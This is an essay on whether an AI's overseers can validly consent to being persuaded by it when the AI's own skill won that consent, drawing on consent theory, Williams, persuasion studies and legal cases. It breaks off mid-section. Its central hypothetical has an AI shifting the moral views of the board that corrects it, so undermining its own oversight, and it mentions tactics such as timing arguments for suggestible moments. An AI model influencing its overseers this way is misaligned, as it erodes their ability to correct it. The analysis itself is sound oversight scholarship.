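# Permission to Persuade When the Persuader's Own Skill Obtained It

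## An AI that asks its overseers for permission to change their minds

Permission to persuade is a problem in the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence. It arises when an AI system that reasons better than its overseers wants to change their moral views and first asks their permission. If the AI's persuasive skill wins that permission, the permission seems to rest on the same power it was meant to authorise. Philosophers have long written about consent and manipulation in medicine, advertising and politics, and psychologists now run experiments on how far chatbots can change people's opinions, including moral ones.

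Suppose a board of twelve people oversees an AI. The members read samples of its answers and mark the ones they think are wrong, and the developer trains the next version on those marks, so the members' moral views shape what the AI becomes. They can also order a retraining or shut the system down. The AI concludes that the board gives too little weight to the suffering of farmed fish. It asks for ten sessions to argue the point, in an opening talk that is partly about the sessions and partly about the fish. The talk is very persuasive, and the board votes to allow the sessions.

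The members are the AI's overseers, the people with authority to correct, retrain or stop it. The AI is the persuader, the stronger reasoner that wants to argue for changing their views.

### Why an AI might ask at all

Most people who want to change a superior's mind on a moral question just start talking. If a campaigner for fish welfare wanted ten meetings with the board, they would ask to schedule them, and nobody would think this raised a deep question about consent. The AI's case differs because of what the board does with its opinions afterwards.

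Suppose the AI is wrong about fish. If it recommends closing a fish farm before the sessions, the members mark the answer as a mistake and training corrects the AI. After ten successful sessions, the members mark the same answer as sound and training reinforces it. The people who would have caught the error now share it, so the AI has altered the check on itself without changing the oversight procedure. The members could not easily tell afterwards that this had happened, because they would also end up agreeing with the AI if it had been right. If the AI asks first, the overseers decide whether to take that risk.

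Forbidding the AI to argue is also risky, because if it is right about fish, the board will keep marking good answers wrong and training its own mistake into each new version. So a developer has reason to want some way for the AI to make its case, and a request for permission is the obvious candidate.

All this matters more because there is evidence that chatbots can change people's moral views. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of small wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their rating (down if it began above five, up if it began below) and four with a control chatbot that did not discuss morality. Ratings that the chatbot tried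 to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 immediately after the conversation and 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings that it tried to raise went from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. The control ratings hardly changed.

The experiment is small, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people give them a second time. The control ratings began near the middle, so such drift would barely show in them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Even so, moving a rating of a story about nepotism by half a point is very different from changing a settled view about animal suffering. The board's AI, though, would have ten sessions and a large advantage in reasoning. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI with misaligned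 objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

### Consent, persuasion and manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as one party agreeing to let another do something to them, under a certain description. A man who lets a physician touch him as part of a cancer examination has consented to the touching only under that description. In the board case, the members consent to the AI's arguing with them, described as ten sessions on farmed fish. Their consent would not cover an eleventh session, a session on insects, or private messages to members who seem to be wavering.

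Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or something a person does. Hurtig cites John Kleinig for a strong version of the second view, in which nothing changes morally between two people until one of them communicates consent to the other. This view suits a board, where a member who privately hopes to hear the AI out has permitted nothing until she votes. Her state of mind still affects whether the vote is valid, because valid consent normally requires relevant information, the capacity to decide and a voluntary choice. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, doesn't count consent as voluntary if someone extracts it by coercion, exploitation, an unfair bargaining advantage or "undue influence". Nobody threatened the board or bargained with it. Undue influence, the vaguest item on that list, is the one that might fit a brilliant opening talk.

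Experimenters mostly use "persuasion" to mean any change of view that talking brings about. Philosophers who contrast it with manipulation mean something narrower, rational persuasion, which is giving someone reasons and letting her weigh them. The AI persuades the board in this sense when it presents the evidence on whether fish feel pain and points out that the members already accept the same kind of evidence about chickens. A member can check the evidence, and she can look for a relevant difference between fish and chickens and raise it the next week.

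Manipulation is harder to pin down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the existing accounts into three rough families, and the board's AI could supply an example for each:

- On one account manipulation bypasses or damages the target's reasoning, often because she does not notice the influence. The AI might learn that members are most suggestible late in the day and save its weakest arguments for then.
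- Other philosophers treat it as trickery, which leads someone into a false belief, a bad reason or an emotion that does not fit the facts. The AI might present as sound an argument that it knows to be faulty.
- A further group describes it as pressure that falls short of coercion. The AI might let a hesitant member know that her colleagues will think her callous.

None of these accounts covers everything people ordinarily call manipulation. Nagging is neither hidden nor deceptive, and a quiet deception need not involve pressure. Some philosophers therefore join the accounts with an "or", which covers more cases but leaves open what those cases have in common. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition will capture the idea. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, calls manipulation a form of power and says that telling it apart from persuasion is important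 and difficult. The "or" version is probably good enough for a board that has to write rules, because the board can forbid hidden influence, trickery and pressure by name without a theory of what unites them.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI can disempower its users, includes criteria for deciding whether an AI has distorted someone's values. Under these criteria, a change of view is genuine moral learning if the person reflects on what the AI said, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents her values. Reflection is worth checking for, but the feeling seems less reliable, because a skilful manipulator would presumably produce it too. In the Hong Kong experiment, participants rated the chatbot that tried to influence their judgments as no more convincing than the neutral one, and Teng and colleagues infer that the influence went unnoticed.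 That inference is indirect, since a person can notice an attempt at persuasion and still give it an average rating, but it gives some reason not to rely much on a member's report that she feels she made up her own mind.

If the opening talk manipulated the board, the case is fairly easy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation notes, people commonly think that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, and medical ethicists widely hold that view. The case is harder if the talk was honest throughout, the AI accepted every argument it made, and the board said yes because the AI is extremely good at persuasion.

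### Permission to argue is not agreement

The board voted on whether to hear the AI's case about fish, not on whether the case was right. A member can agree to listen and still be unconvinced after all ten sessions. Someone who has cared about fish for years might also vote no because she thinks an AI should not lobby the people who correct it.

In practice the two are easily mixed, as the opening talk shows. The talk was partly about fish, so some members may have voted for the sessions because they already half believed the conclusion. Their vote would then already express some agreement with it. This matters if anyone later cites the vote as proof that the board freely chose to be open to the argument, because the argument would already have begun to persuade those members. A member who voted yes because the question seemed important and her own view of it seemed poorly developed did something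 different, but the minutes record both votes the same way.

Permission to argue also doesn't commit the members to marking the AI's answers differently. Even if all twelve come to agree about fish, they still have to make that decision, and they could reasonably wait a year before they do.

### What the board's yes has to do

Consent can do at least three jobs, and a yes may manage one of them and fail at another.

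One function of consent is to waive a claim. *Overview on the metaphysics of consent* (2019), which summarises a chapter by the philosopher Schnüriger, gives the standard picture. A car's owner has a claim that another person not use it, that person has a matching duty to her, and she has the power to waive the claim. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes consent of this kind as releasing people from duties. Healey (2016), in *The Power of Consent*, points out that people generally assume they can waive rights this way without having a detailed account of why it works, and looks for the explanation in rights holders' interests.

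The board may have no claim to waive, since nobody has a general right not to hear an argument. But people also ask permission where no right is at stake. *The Scope of Consent* gives the example of asking before taking the empty seat beside a stranger on a train. Consent can also lift duties under rules that people have set up by agreement, so a developer can give the board a claim by writing a rule that the AI may not set out to change its overseers' values without their permission. The AI then has a duty that the board can waive by saying yes. This kind of waiver can be valid even if the board gives it unwisely, just as a bad driver who borrows a car with the owner's permission isn't stealing it, even if she lent it for a silly reason.

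A yes can also serve as evidence. One argument for informed consent in medicine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject explains, is that patients are typically the best judges of their own good and care about it far more than their doctors do. A patient's agreement to an operation is therefore some evidence that it is worth having by her own standards. In the same way, the board's yes might indicate that the AI's case deserves ten sessions of twelve people's time. The members know their own schedules and doubts better than the AI does, but they are less well placed to judge whether a stronger reasoner's argument is any good. Twelve people who reach the same answer separately provide much better evidence than one, but these twelve based their votes on the same talk, so any mistake it induced is likely to affect several votes.

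Successful sessions would also change the values by which the members judge whether the sessions were worthwhile, and the members cannot fully know beforehand what that would be like. Medical ethicists face the same problem with treatments that alter a patient's core preferences. Some reply that consent remains valid if the patient knows how little she can foresee and chooses the treatment anyway. That may make her consent valid as a waiver, but it does not help her judge what she would be like after the treatment.

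The permission's remaining function is to confer authority. Some philosophers understand autonomy as a domain in which a person keeps the final say, even when she is badly informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent adds an asymmetry: a patient's refusal is often binding even when she lacks the information or capacity to give valid consent. Likewise, if the board had turned the AI down for poor reasons, the AI would still have had to stop. A yes has to meet stricter conditions because it lets the AI act within the overseers' domain, in this case on the standards they use to correct it. The board also differs from a patient, who decides about her own body, because its members hold their power over the AI on behalf of other people, such as the developer and the public who live with what the AI does. A member can waive her personal claim to be left in peace, but the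 terms of her office determine whether she can also let the AI argue about the standards used to correct it.

The board's approval has to waive a duty, authorise the sessions and provide evidence that they are worthwhile. The waiver is the easiest of these to secure and the least interesting, since the developer can create or remove the duty by rewriting a rule. The authority and the evidence matter more, because if someone later complains that the AI tampered with its own oversight, the AI's defenders will answer that the board authorised the sessions and thought them worthwhile. These are also the two that a persuasive opening talk puts most in doubt. If the talk would have won the vote however weak the case about fish was, the vote is poor evidence for that case. The vote's authority is threatened too, because under a principle of Bernard Williams's, acceptance does not count if the power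 being justified produced it.

The designer of such a request therefore has to find a way of asking that would give a yes authority and make it depend on whether the case deserves a hearing. A judge reviewing the vote afterwards has to decide how far it meets those two conditions. Both will look at much the same things: the wording and limits of the request, who put it to the board, whether the members had their own adviser, when they voted, and whether anyone measured what moved them. In the board case, the AI wrote and delivered the request, nobody spoke on the other side, the members voted right after the talk, and no one had asked them beforehand what they would say without it.

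## Why permission won by the persuader's own skill may count for nothing

The case against the board's vote has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The AI may set out to change the board's moral views only with the board's permission.
2. The board said yes because the AI spoke so persuasively, and would otherwise have refused.
3. The skill that won the vote is the same skill that the vote lets the AI use in the ten sessions.
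4. If someone needs permission to use a power over other people, their acceptance does not count as permission when that same power produced it.
5. So the board's yes does not count as permission, and the AI still has none.

A yes of this sort is circular consent, permission to argue that the persuader won with the very skill it was asking to use.

Whether the AI needs permission at all (premise 1) depends partly on whether the developer has written such a rule. Nobody has checked whether the members would otherwise have refused (premise 2). The two skills are the same (premise 3) in the AI's case, because it used argument to get permission to argue, but they would differ in most of the cases that medical ethicists worry about. A surgeon may talk a patient into an operation too smoothly, but she is asking for permission to cut, and her skill with a scalpel had no part in getting the patient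 to agree.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and examples can be found both for and against it. Suppose a hypnotist puts a woman into a trance without asking and, while she is in it, gets her to agree to hypnosis. Nobody would accept that as permission. But suppose instead that a fundraiser rings her doorbell and, by being funny and likeable, gets her to give him ten minutes to talk about his charity. Hardly anyone would call that permission void. Both men used their power to influence her to get permission to use it, so the argument needs to explain why this voids the permission in one case but not the other. The board's AI probably uses methods more like the fundraiser's, though its effects could be closer to the hypnotist's.

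The half of the opening talk about fish raises a separate problem. If the rule forbids the AI to try to influence the members' moral views without permission, that half broke the rule before anyone voted, and the developer could deal with it like any other breach. The circularity argument would still apply to a talk that was only about the sessions.

### Which kind of permission the argument defeats

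The board's yes has to waive a duty, provide evidence that the sessions are worthwhile and authorise them, and circularity affects these jobs differently.

Permission won by skill mostly still works as a waiver. The woman at the door cannot complain afterwards that the fundraiser took ten minutes of her evening, even if she only agreed because he made her laugh. She knew what she was agreeing to and could have shut the door. The same goes for a board member's personal claim to be left in peace. She would have a complaint if the talk had overridden her judgment, but that is the ordinary complaint of undue influence, which would apply whatever the AI had asked for. The permission may not satisfy the developer's rule, however. A developer who requires the board's permission because it worries about the AI's persuasiveness presumably doesn't want the AI to get that permission by being persuasive.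 The developer would be wise to write this into the rule, since otherwise the AI's defenders can point to the vote and say that the AI met the condition.

The yes is more vulnerable as evidence that the case deserves a hearing, but the circularity itself is not the problem. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often overseers say yes when a case deserves a hearing than when it does not. If an AI could win the vote for almost any cause, the vote would be worthless as evidence about this one. But another AI might ask for a hearing only rarely, and only after testing its case against the best objections it can find. Even if it won every vote through sheer skill, so that all its permissions were circular, each yes would still be fairly good evidence that the case was worth hearing. A human campaigner who wins the members over with an excellent lunch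 has a permission that is not circular, yet it is no evidence about the merits of the case.

The argument most undermines the vote's authority. For the members to authorise the sessions, they have to be the ones who decide whether the sessions happen. If the AI's skill settled the question, then the AI determined the outcome, even though the members held a vote and counted it correctly. This is true even if the AI made a good case, because the authority to decide includes the authority to turn down good cases. The woman at the door was also swayed by someone else's charm, but the ten minutes were her own and she bore the consequences of choosing badly, whereas the board members hold their power on behalf of people who were not in the room.

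### Williams's principle and the word "sole"

Premise 4 is related to a principle that Bernard Williams proposed for states. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, Williams (2005) argues that a legitimate state differs from one group of people terrorising another because it offers each of its subjects a justification for its power over them, and that superior strength is not a justification. The need for a justification arises when the stronger party claims that the weaker would be wrong to resist. Williams contrasts this with ancient Sparta, which openly regarded its Helot slaves as enemies. In at least one period, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on the Helots when they took office. The Spartans claimed no authority over the Helots, so there was no such claim for the Helots to accept or reject.

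A state could try to justify its power by raising subjects to accept whatever it tells them. Under Williams's Critical Theory Principle, people's acceptance of a justification "does not count" if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. He considers it an easy case for this principle when women or members of a subordinate race accept the stories that rank them lower.

Something similar happens on a small scale if a member of the public later objects to the fish sessions and the AI's defenders answer that the board authorised them and that the complaint is out of order. The defenders are claiming authority for what the AI did, so it is fair to ask how the board came to accept the sessions.

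The principle does not transfer perfectly, because it is about coercive power and the AI threatened nobody. Williams also concedes that the hard part is deciding when power has "produced" acceptance in the relevant sense. He had worked on that difficulty in an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), where he imagines people at the bottom of a hierarchy who believe it is just and begin to think about where that belief came from. They notice that they hold it only because teachers from the ruling group trained them to, and that these teachers' claim to know about justice rests on the system they are defending. They can also see why the teachers would believe in the system even if it were unjust, since it keeps them in power. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) quotes the conclusion that someone who learns that another's power is the "sole reason" she accepts a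 moral claim "will have no reason to go on accepting it".

A board member could reason in much the same way. She believes that the AI's case deserves ten sessions, but when she asks herself why, she finds only that the AI made it sound that way. She then looks for an independent reason to trust the AI on such matters. The AI may have a good record on the answers the board has marked, but on moral questions those marks show only how often it agreed with the board. They cannot show that it is the better judge where the two disagree. She can also explain its advocacy without supposing that it is right about fish. An AI that had picked up a mistaken view in training would argue for it just as sincerely, and one trying to loosen the board's control might well start with a sympathetic topic.

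Without the word "sole", hardly any belief would survive this kind of reflection. Children learn multiplication from adults who make them sit still and listen, and many would not learn it otherwise. Williams accepts that education involves power but thinks that what pupils learn can still survive reflection, partly because a mathematics teacher shows them how to find the answers themselves. After a while, the teacher's power is no longer the only cause of their belief. Similarly, every successful request owes something to how well someone made it, and if that were enough to void the answer, only clumsy requests could obtain valid permission. But the word "sole" also makes the test easy to pass. A persuader nearly always supplies some reasons along with the charm, so a member can nearly always name a reason for her vote, and that reason may also have come from the AI.

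### Would the board have agreed to a plain request?

Someone reviewing the vote could ask the more practical question of whether the members would have agreed if they had heard no talk and had only read a short note stating the topic, the number of sessions and what the AI hoped to change. If so, the AI's skill was not the only reason they agreed, and premise 2 is false. If not, the permission depended on the talk, and the circularity argument succeeds.

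Whether the permission depended on the talk has to be worked out for the board as a whole. Suppose the vote was nine to three, seven votes were enough, and the three opponents would have voted no in any case. If only six of the nine would have agreed to the note, the permission depended on the talk, even though most of the AI's supporters would have agreed without it. If seven would have agreed to the note, the permission didn't depend on the talk, even if the talk persuaded the other two.

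A fair comparison would keep the information the same. If the talk included striking and accurate figures about fish farming, and those figures alone would have won the vote, it would be odd to attribute the result to the AI's skill. So the note should contain the relevant facts. But Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that AI out-persuaded human experts in written dialogue, think its advantage comes from the large volume of information it delivers in a conversation. If that is true of the board's AI, a note with all the same facts would keep much of the persuasive power that the comparison was meant to remove. The reviewer would have to ask how the members would have voted if given the facts a neutral person would have picked, and people will disagree about which those are.

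The test also wrongly fails some votes and wrongly passes others. One member would have thrown the note away because animals bore her, but she became interested during the talk, thought hard and voted yes. Her vote fails the test although she used her judgement more than she otherwise would have. Another member would have agreed to the note, but she actually voted yes because the AI hinted that her colleagues would think her callous. Her vote passes although the AI manipulated her. In a case like hers, it would be reasonable to uphold the permission and still correct the AI for the manipulation.

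The woman who let the fundraiser talk would probably have ignored his leaflet, so her permission fails the test as well. But she has less reason to be suspicious than the board does. Aytac draws on a distinction between benign and malignant circularity. People cannot avoid using some sources to check those same sources (they use memory to check memory, for example), but the circularity becomes malignant when they already have reason to doubt the source. The woman has no particular reason to think that this man could talk her into anything. The board is dealing with a system that reasons better than its members do, and part of the board's job is to catch the system's moral mistakes.

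Williams's own test is whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. A board could try a version of this by explaining to the members what had moved them and asking them to vote again. But the members would be judging by their current beliefs, which the AI would already have influenced. As Aytac notes, Williams did not think it was enough to measure a justification against what people currently believe.

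### Bad evidence or domination

Philosophers who take Williams's principle seriously disagree about what is wrong with acceptance that power has produced. In *Critical Responsiveness*, Rossi argues that the fault is epistemic, meaning that it lies in how people formed their beliefs. The powerful should not be judges in their own affairs, and they become so when they shape the beliefs by which others judge them. For example, the belief that father knows best is unreliable if people acquired it in families that fathers ran. Rossi compares this to peer review, where an author may be the best critic of their own paper, but a journal editor would be reckless to rely on the author's own review.

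The board relied on something very like an author's review of her own paper. The AI wrote the request, argued for it and supplied the considerations the members used to assess it. An author's review of her own paper is no more useful to an editor when the author is honest, so the comparison doesn't imply that the AI acted in bad faith.

Aytac agrees that the principle is epistemic but thinks this is a problem for Williams, who wanted to use it to detect subtle forms of coercion. Suppose a ruler discriminates against a minority. The majority come to feel that the ruler is on their side and accept his claim to power out of loyalty. The ruler's power produced this acceptance, so it does not count under the principle. Yet the ruler has coerced only the minority. Aytac compares the majority to a citizen who sees the police arrest an attacker and becomes careless about her own safety. The police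 have influenced her beliefs, perhaps for the worse, but they have not dominated her. The ruler is also not hiding a clearer view from the majority, because the same loyalty clouds his judgement.

Aytac therefore adds a condition. Acceptance does not count if the power alone created it and the powerful exercised that power, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is in question. This does little to help the board's AI, which spoke to the members themselves. It might help an AI that had never addressed them. Suppose the AI had beaten a rival company's system in a public debate, and the members, proud of the AI, granted the sessions out of loyalty. Their vote could count under Aytac's revised principle. Rossi would presumably still reject it, because it would be a poor guide to whether the case deserved a hearing. A reviewer who needs the vote as evidence has reason to side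 with Rossi here, even if nobody overpowered the board.

It is also unclear whether an honest talk dominates anyone. Aytac counts a state's manipulation as indirect coercion when it deprives people of informed choice, the rulers deliberately control it, and it rests on an original act of force, such as censoring the press. An AI that makes an honest case to a willing audience has censored nothing and may leave the members better informed. The board case could then be another in which acceptance fails Williams's test without domination. If so, it would be an exaggeration to call the talk oppressive. The right complaint is that the members had no independent check on the AI, which is a serious problem in a body whose job is to check it.

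Cozzaglio and Greene (2019), in *Can power be self‐legitimating?*, defend an older standard, the sociologist Max Weber's. Weber distinguished people who obey out of fear or self-interest from people who obey because they believe their rulers have a right to rule. Cozzaglio and Greene argue that rulers who depend on such belief have to uphold the values behind it and act responsibly, which gives their subjects grounds for criticising them when they don't. They consider this consistent with the maxim that power cannot legitimate itself, though Rossi also reports them as giving significant weight to support that political power itself generates. The two positions are compatible if a ruler can cause people's support without controlling the values they judge him by. For example, a king who has taught his subjects that kings must be just can still lose their support by being unjust.

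Rossi describes a dilemma that Cozzaglio and Greene pose for Williams. If Williams says that using power to shape people's beliefs is wrong, he relies on the sort of moral premise that he wanted political theory to do without. If he says that doing so is incompatible with genuine politics, he assumes what he has to prove. Rossi answers that people cannot tell whether they live under a genuine political order or disguised domination when those in power have distorted their understanding of it. Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, defends Williams more directly against critics who say that he tacitly relies on moral claims. This part of the dispute matters less to a developer, who can rely on moral premises when writing rules for an AI.

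Weber's standard suggests a defence of the board's vote. The members believe that an AI should be honest with them, keep to what it asked for and accept correction. They could say that their support is well founded, however it came about, as long as the AI does these things, and that they can withdraw it if the AI stops. But the AI wants permission to change some of the values by which the members judge it. Sessions confined to fish might not change their views about honesty and correction. However, an argument that the board has been wrong about fish for years is also an argument that some of the board's corrections were mistakes, and it could easily become an argument for deferring to the AI.

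### Judging a permission by its origin

One objection is that the whole approach commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. If the AI tells a member that fish avoid places where they have been hurt, the claim is true or false regardless of who told her or why.

That is right about the claim, and it would be a mistake to infer from a void vote that the board gives fish the correct weight. But a vote is an act, and what an act counts as often depends on how it came about. A will signed at gunpoint is invalid even if it leaves the money to the right people. Rossi avoids the fallacy in a similar way, arguing that the discovery that power produced people's belief in an institution removes a reason for supporting it but leaves open whether the institution is any good. Similarly, an editor who discards an author's review of her own paper has learned nothing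 about the paper and needs another review.

The board can easily apply the same kind of remedy by voting again in better conditions. If the members have meanwhile read about fish on their own and still want the sessions, the fact that the AI first interested them in the subject is no objection. Williams would have agreed, since he did not think a belief is discredited just because someone's power caused it.

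### The force of the better argument

A more serious objection is that good argument is not the relevant kind of power. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that in a discussion free of domination, the only force is that of the better argument. Perhaps the AI won the vote simply because it had a good case. If so, the board responded to reasons that anyone could have presented, and those reasons do not belong to the AI in the way that an army belongs to a dictator. Williams's principle is about coercion, and the AI coerced no one.

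Williams thought the line was less clear than that. In *Truth and Truthfulness* he calls persuasion a species of power even when it is rational, and he says that good teachers win their pupils over partly by a kind of seduction. In the later essay he adds that the power to justify "may itself be a power", though it is more than the power to coerce. According to *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Forst, another political philosopher, holds that one agent exercises power over another by affecting the reasons on which the other acts, whether through sound justification or through manipulation. The AI had power over the board in this sense. But the account is neutral about whether such power is good or bad, so it gives no reason to void the vote. If all persuasion is power, premise 4 cannot be about power in general, because it would then also void the permission that the fundraiser got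 at the door.

Habermas's picture also depends on how the participants behave. He says that citizens who make laws together may not take part simply as people out to succeed, and Williams asks what happens if they do. The AI's opening talk was an attempt to win a vote. Even if the AI accepted every argument it gave, it may have chosen those arguments because they were the most likely to work on these twelve people.

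A reviewer could therefore ask whether the AI would have won the same vote for the opposite cause. Suppose it had concluded that the board worries too much about fish and had asked for ten sessions to say so. If it would have lost that vote, the merits of the case helped decide the outcome, and the objection succeeds to that extent. If it would have won just as easily, the quality of the case explains very little. The Hong Kong experiment gives some cause for concern because Teng and colleagues' chatbot moved ratings both up and down. But it argued towards the middle of the scale unless a first rating was already exactly there, and moderate views may just be easier to defend.

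The volume of information is also a problem for the objection, because an argument can persuade by its own force only if the listener can assess it. If the AI makes forty claims in an hour, a member may check five and accept the other thirty-five because she trusts the AI, with no independent way of knowing whether it deserves that trust.

Good arguments would not be enough to make the AI's influence acceptable, even if the members could check them all. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes that influence towards a desirable goal remains ethically problematic if it bypasses people's reasoning or their consent. An AI that uses excellent arguments does not bypass the members' reasoning, but it could still bypass their consent, for instance by sending those arguments to members who had voted not to hear them.

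### Conversation between equals

A separate objection to Premise 1 is that adults in a free society do not need permission to argue with one another about fish. If the AI doesn't need permission either, it may argue its case even if the board's permission is void.

Stuart Armstrong gives a reason for doubt in a short post, *New circumstances, new values?*. Most people would see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees, but would object to brainwashing people into perfect obedience. Armstrong raises the possibility that the conversation is the brainwashing. At the time of the post, no human could rewrite most other people's goals in ten minutes of talk, but he thinks an AI may well be able to, and points out that people have fallen in love in less time. He concludes that people's preferences about conversation are not a sufficient guide, because their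 approval of it depends partly on what conversations normally do, and it is hard to say how much.

The Hong Kong result falls far short of brainwashing. The average shifts were modest, and Teng and colleagues found that the chatbot had a limited and inconsistent influence on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer. But they used a general-purpose commercial model steered with written instructions, and it had only five minutes for each scenario, while the board's AI would have far longer.

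Armstrong's example does not have to be realistic to answer the objection. People are free to argue without asking permission because we assume their listeners can interrupt, check a claim, talk to a friend or change their minds back the next morning. These defences presumably weaken gradually as the speaker becomes more capable, so requiring permission should become reasonable at some point well short of brainwashing. Nobody knows exactly where the board's AI falls relative to that point, but a developer can write a cautious rule before finding out.

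The board's role is another reason for requiring permission, and it would apply even to an AI of average eloquence. A litigant can say what he likes about his case to his neighbours, but he may not discuss it privately with the judge, even if she is far cleverer than he is, because she will decide the case and the other side must have a chance to answer. The board's members decide whether the AI's answers stand, so it makes sense to restrict how the AI may approach them. If the objection succeeded, it would also be awkward for the AI's defenders, who would have to defend the talk itself because they could no longer answer complaints by citing the vote.

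Armstrong's example also raises a problem for the plain request. Suppose the note had simply asked for ten conversations about fish. The members might well have agreed without any persuasion, because ten conversations sound harmless. Their agreement wouldn't be circular, and it would easily pass the counterfactual test. But they would have had in mind the sort of conversations they have with each other. If ten sessions with this AI would probably change most of their minds whatever the truth about fish, the note left out what they most needed to know.

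## How the request should be worded and limited

Warning the members how ten sessions would probably affect them would be more honest than just asking for ten conversations. But the request would be longer, and its writer would have to decide how to phrase the warning, how much to say about fish and what to leave out. Any of those decisions could push the members towards yes or no. Asking for permission to persuade can itself be persuasion, and companies have got into legal trouble over something very similar.

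### Asking people whether they want marketing

In August 2016 the airline Flybe sent more than 3.3 million emails headed "Are your details correct?" to people who had told it they didn't want its marketing. The emails asked them to update their details and marketing preferences, and said that those who did so might be entered in a prize draw. Honda's European arm emailed 289,790 people to find out whether they wanted marketing, under the subject line "Would you like to hear from Honda?" *ICO Issues Fine for Marketing Emails Disguised as Service Messages* (Macmillan and Choi) reports that subject line and explains that a design flaw had left the company with no record of these people's wishes. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2017), fined Flybe £70,000 and Honda £13,000, reasoning that an email asking whether people want marketing "is still marketing".

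Flybe is easy to condemn because it wrote to people who had already refused and offered them a prize. Honda's case is more useful for a designer. Its question was about as neutral as a question can be, and the company believed it was doing customer service that would help it comply with the law. The regulator objected because Honda had sent the email to get people to accept marketing, regardless of whether it persuaded anyone.

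Macmillan and Choi conclude that a company may not email someone to ask for consent to marketing unless it already has consent for that email. The company can avoid an endless regress of requests by asking when the customer contacts it. The ICO's *Guidance on direct marketing using electronic mail*, updated in April 2026, gives the example of a customer who rings a restaurant to book a table (in the chapter *How do we comply with the PECR electronic mail marketing rules?*). The restaurant may ask during the call whether she would like texts about its discounts, and it needs no prior permission to ask because she started the conversation. A board could similarly open a regular slot in which the AI may submit requests, and forbid it to ask at any other time.

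Companies still normally need consent before sending unsolicited marketing emails to individuals, though since February 2026 charities have had an exception for people who have supported them or shown an interest in their work. In its advice on service messages, such as appointment reminders, the ICO warns that a message meant to get a particular person to do something is likely to be marketing, even if that isn't its main purpose. Honda's email would probably count as marketing under that advice too.

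The regulator's conditions for a valid request would suit the board fairly well. The company must give its name, say what type of message it wants to send, keep the request separate from other matters and let people refuse without suffering for it. People must actively agree, so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. The AI's opening talk broke at least one of these conditions, because it mixed the request for sessions with an argument about fish.

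But these rules mainly protect people from messages they never asked for, and don't cover a restaurant manager so charming that nearly every caller gives permission.

### Lawyers, accountants and training in persuasion

American courts have considered the skill of the person asking. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978), an Ohio lawyer heard about a car accident and went to see the two injured women, both eighteen. One was in traction in hospital, and on a later visit she signed an agreement giving him a third of whatever she recovered. He visited the other at home, uninvited, on the day she left hospital. She told him she didn't really understand what was going on, then said "O.K." to the same terms. Both soon tried to dismiss him. Ohio suspended him indefinitely, and the Supreme Court upheld the suspension.

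The lawyer argued that nobody had proved he had harmed either woman. The Court replied that Ohio didn't have to prove it, because the state could forbid this kind of approach to prevent harm. It gave several reasons, and most of them fit the board's opening talk. A request made in person often demands an answer on the spot, "without providing an opportunity for comparison or reflection". The listener hears only one side. It is hard to establish afterwards what happened because there is usually no witness, although the board's talk had twelve. The Court also thought the danger greater when the person asking is "a professional trained in the art of persuasion".

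Fifteen years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Edenfield et al. v. Fane* (1993), an accountant challenged a similar ban in Florida. He liked to find business clients by phoning executives and arranging to meet them. This time eight of the nine justices sided with him. The official summary of the decision contrasts lawyers, who are trained in persuasion, with accountants, whose training emphasises independence and objectivity.

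Besides the difference in training, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the executives met the accountant in their own offices at a time they chose, and could check his references before hiring him. Florida had produced no studies or even anecdotes to show that accountants who approached clients were deceiving or pressuring them. The Court said that even a preventive rule has to address a real problem. Justice O'Connor, dissenting in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), did not think lawyers and accountants differed so much. In her view, a lawyer's power over a client comes from expertise as well as training in persuasion, and an accountant's expertise can overawe a naive client just as easily.

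The board's AI has the expertise that worried O'Connor, and arguably the training too. It has been trained for years on the members' marks, which reward answers that these twelve people approve of, whereas no lawyer gets to practise on the same jury for years. This may have taught the AI how to persuade the board, though nobody intended it to.

The constitutional issue doesn't apply here, since a developer restricting its own AI isn't a state restricting a citizen's speech. Still, the developer should be able to show that its restriction guards against a real harm, which Florida failed to do.

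### How hard it is to say no

People agree to things they don't want simply because someone has asked them. Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, ran three experiments on intrusive requests. In the first, they asked people to unlock their phones and let an experimenter read their web search history, and 92% agreed. In another group, who only imagined being asked, 27% thought they would agree. The gap appeared again when experimenters asked to search people's bags, in a more representative sample, and when the researchers paid people for accurate predictions.

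The people who only imagined the request also thought they would feel freer to refuse than those who faced it actually felt. Greco (2024), in *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent*, reports that almost 95% of people complied in one of the comparisons. Those who had only imagined the request guessed about 44% on average, and even those who had just faced it guessed only about 67%.

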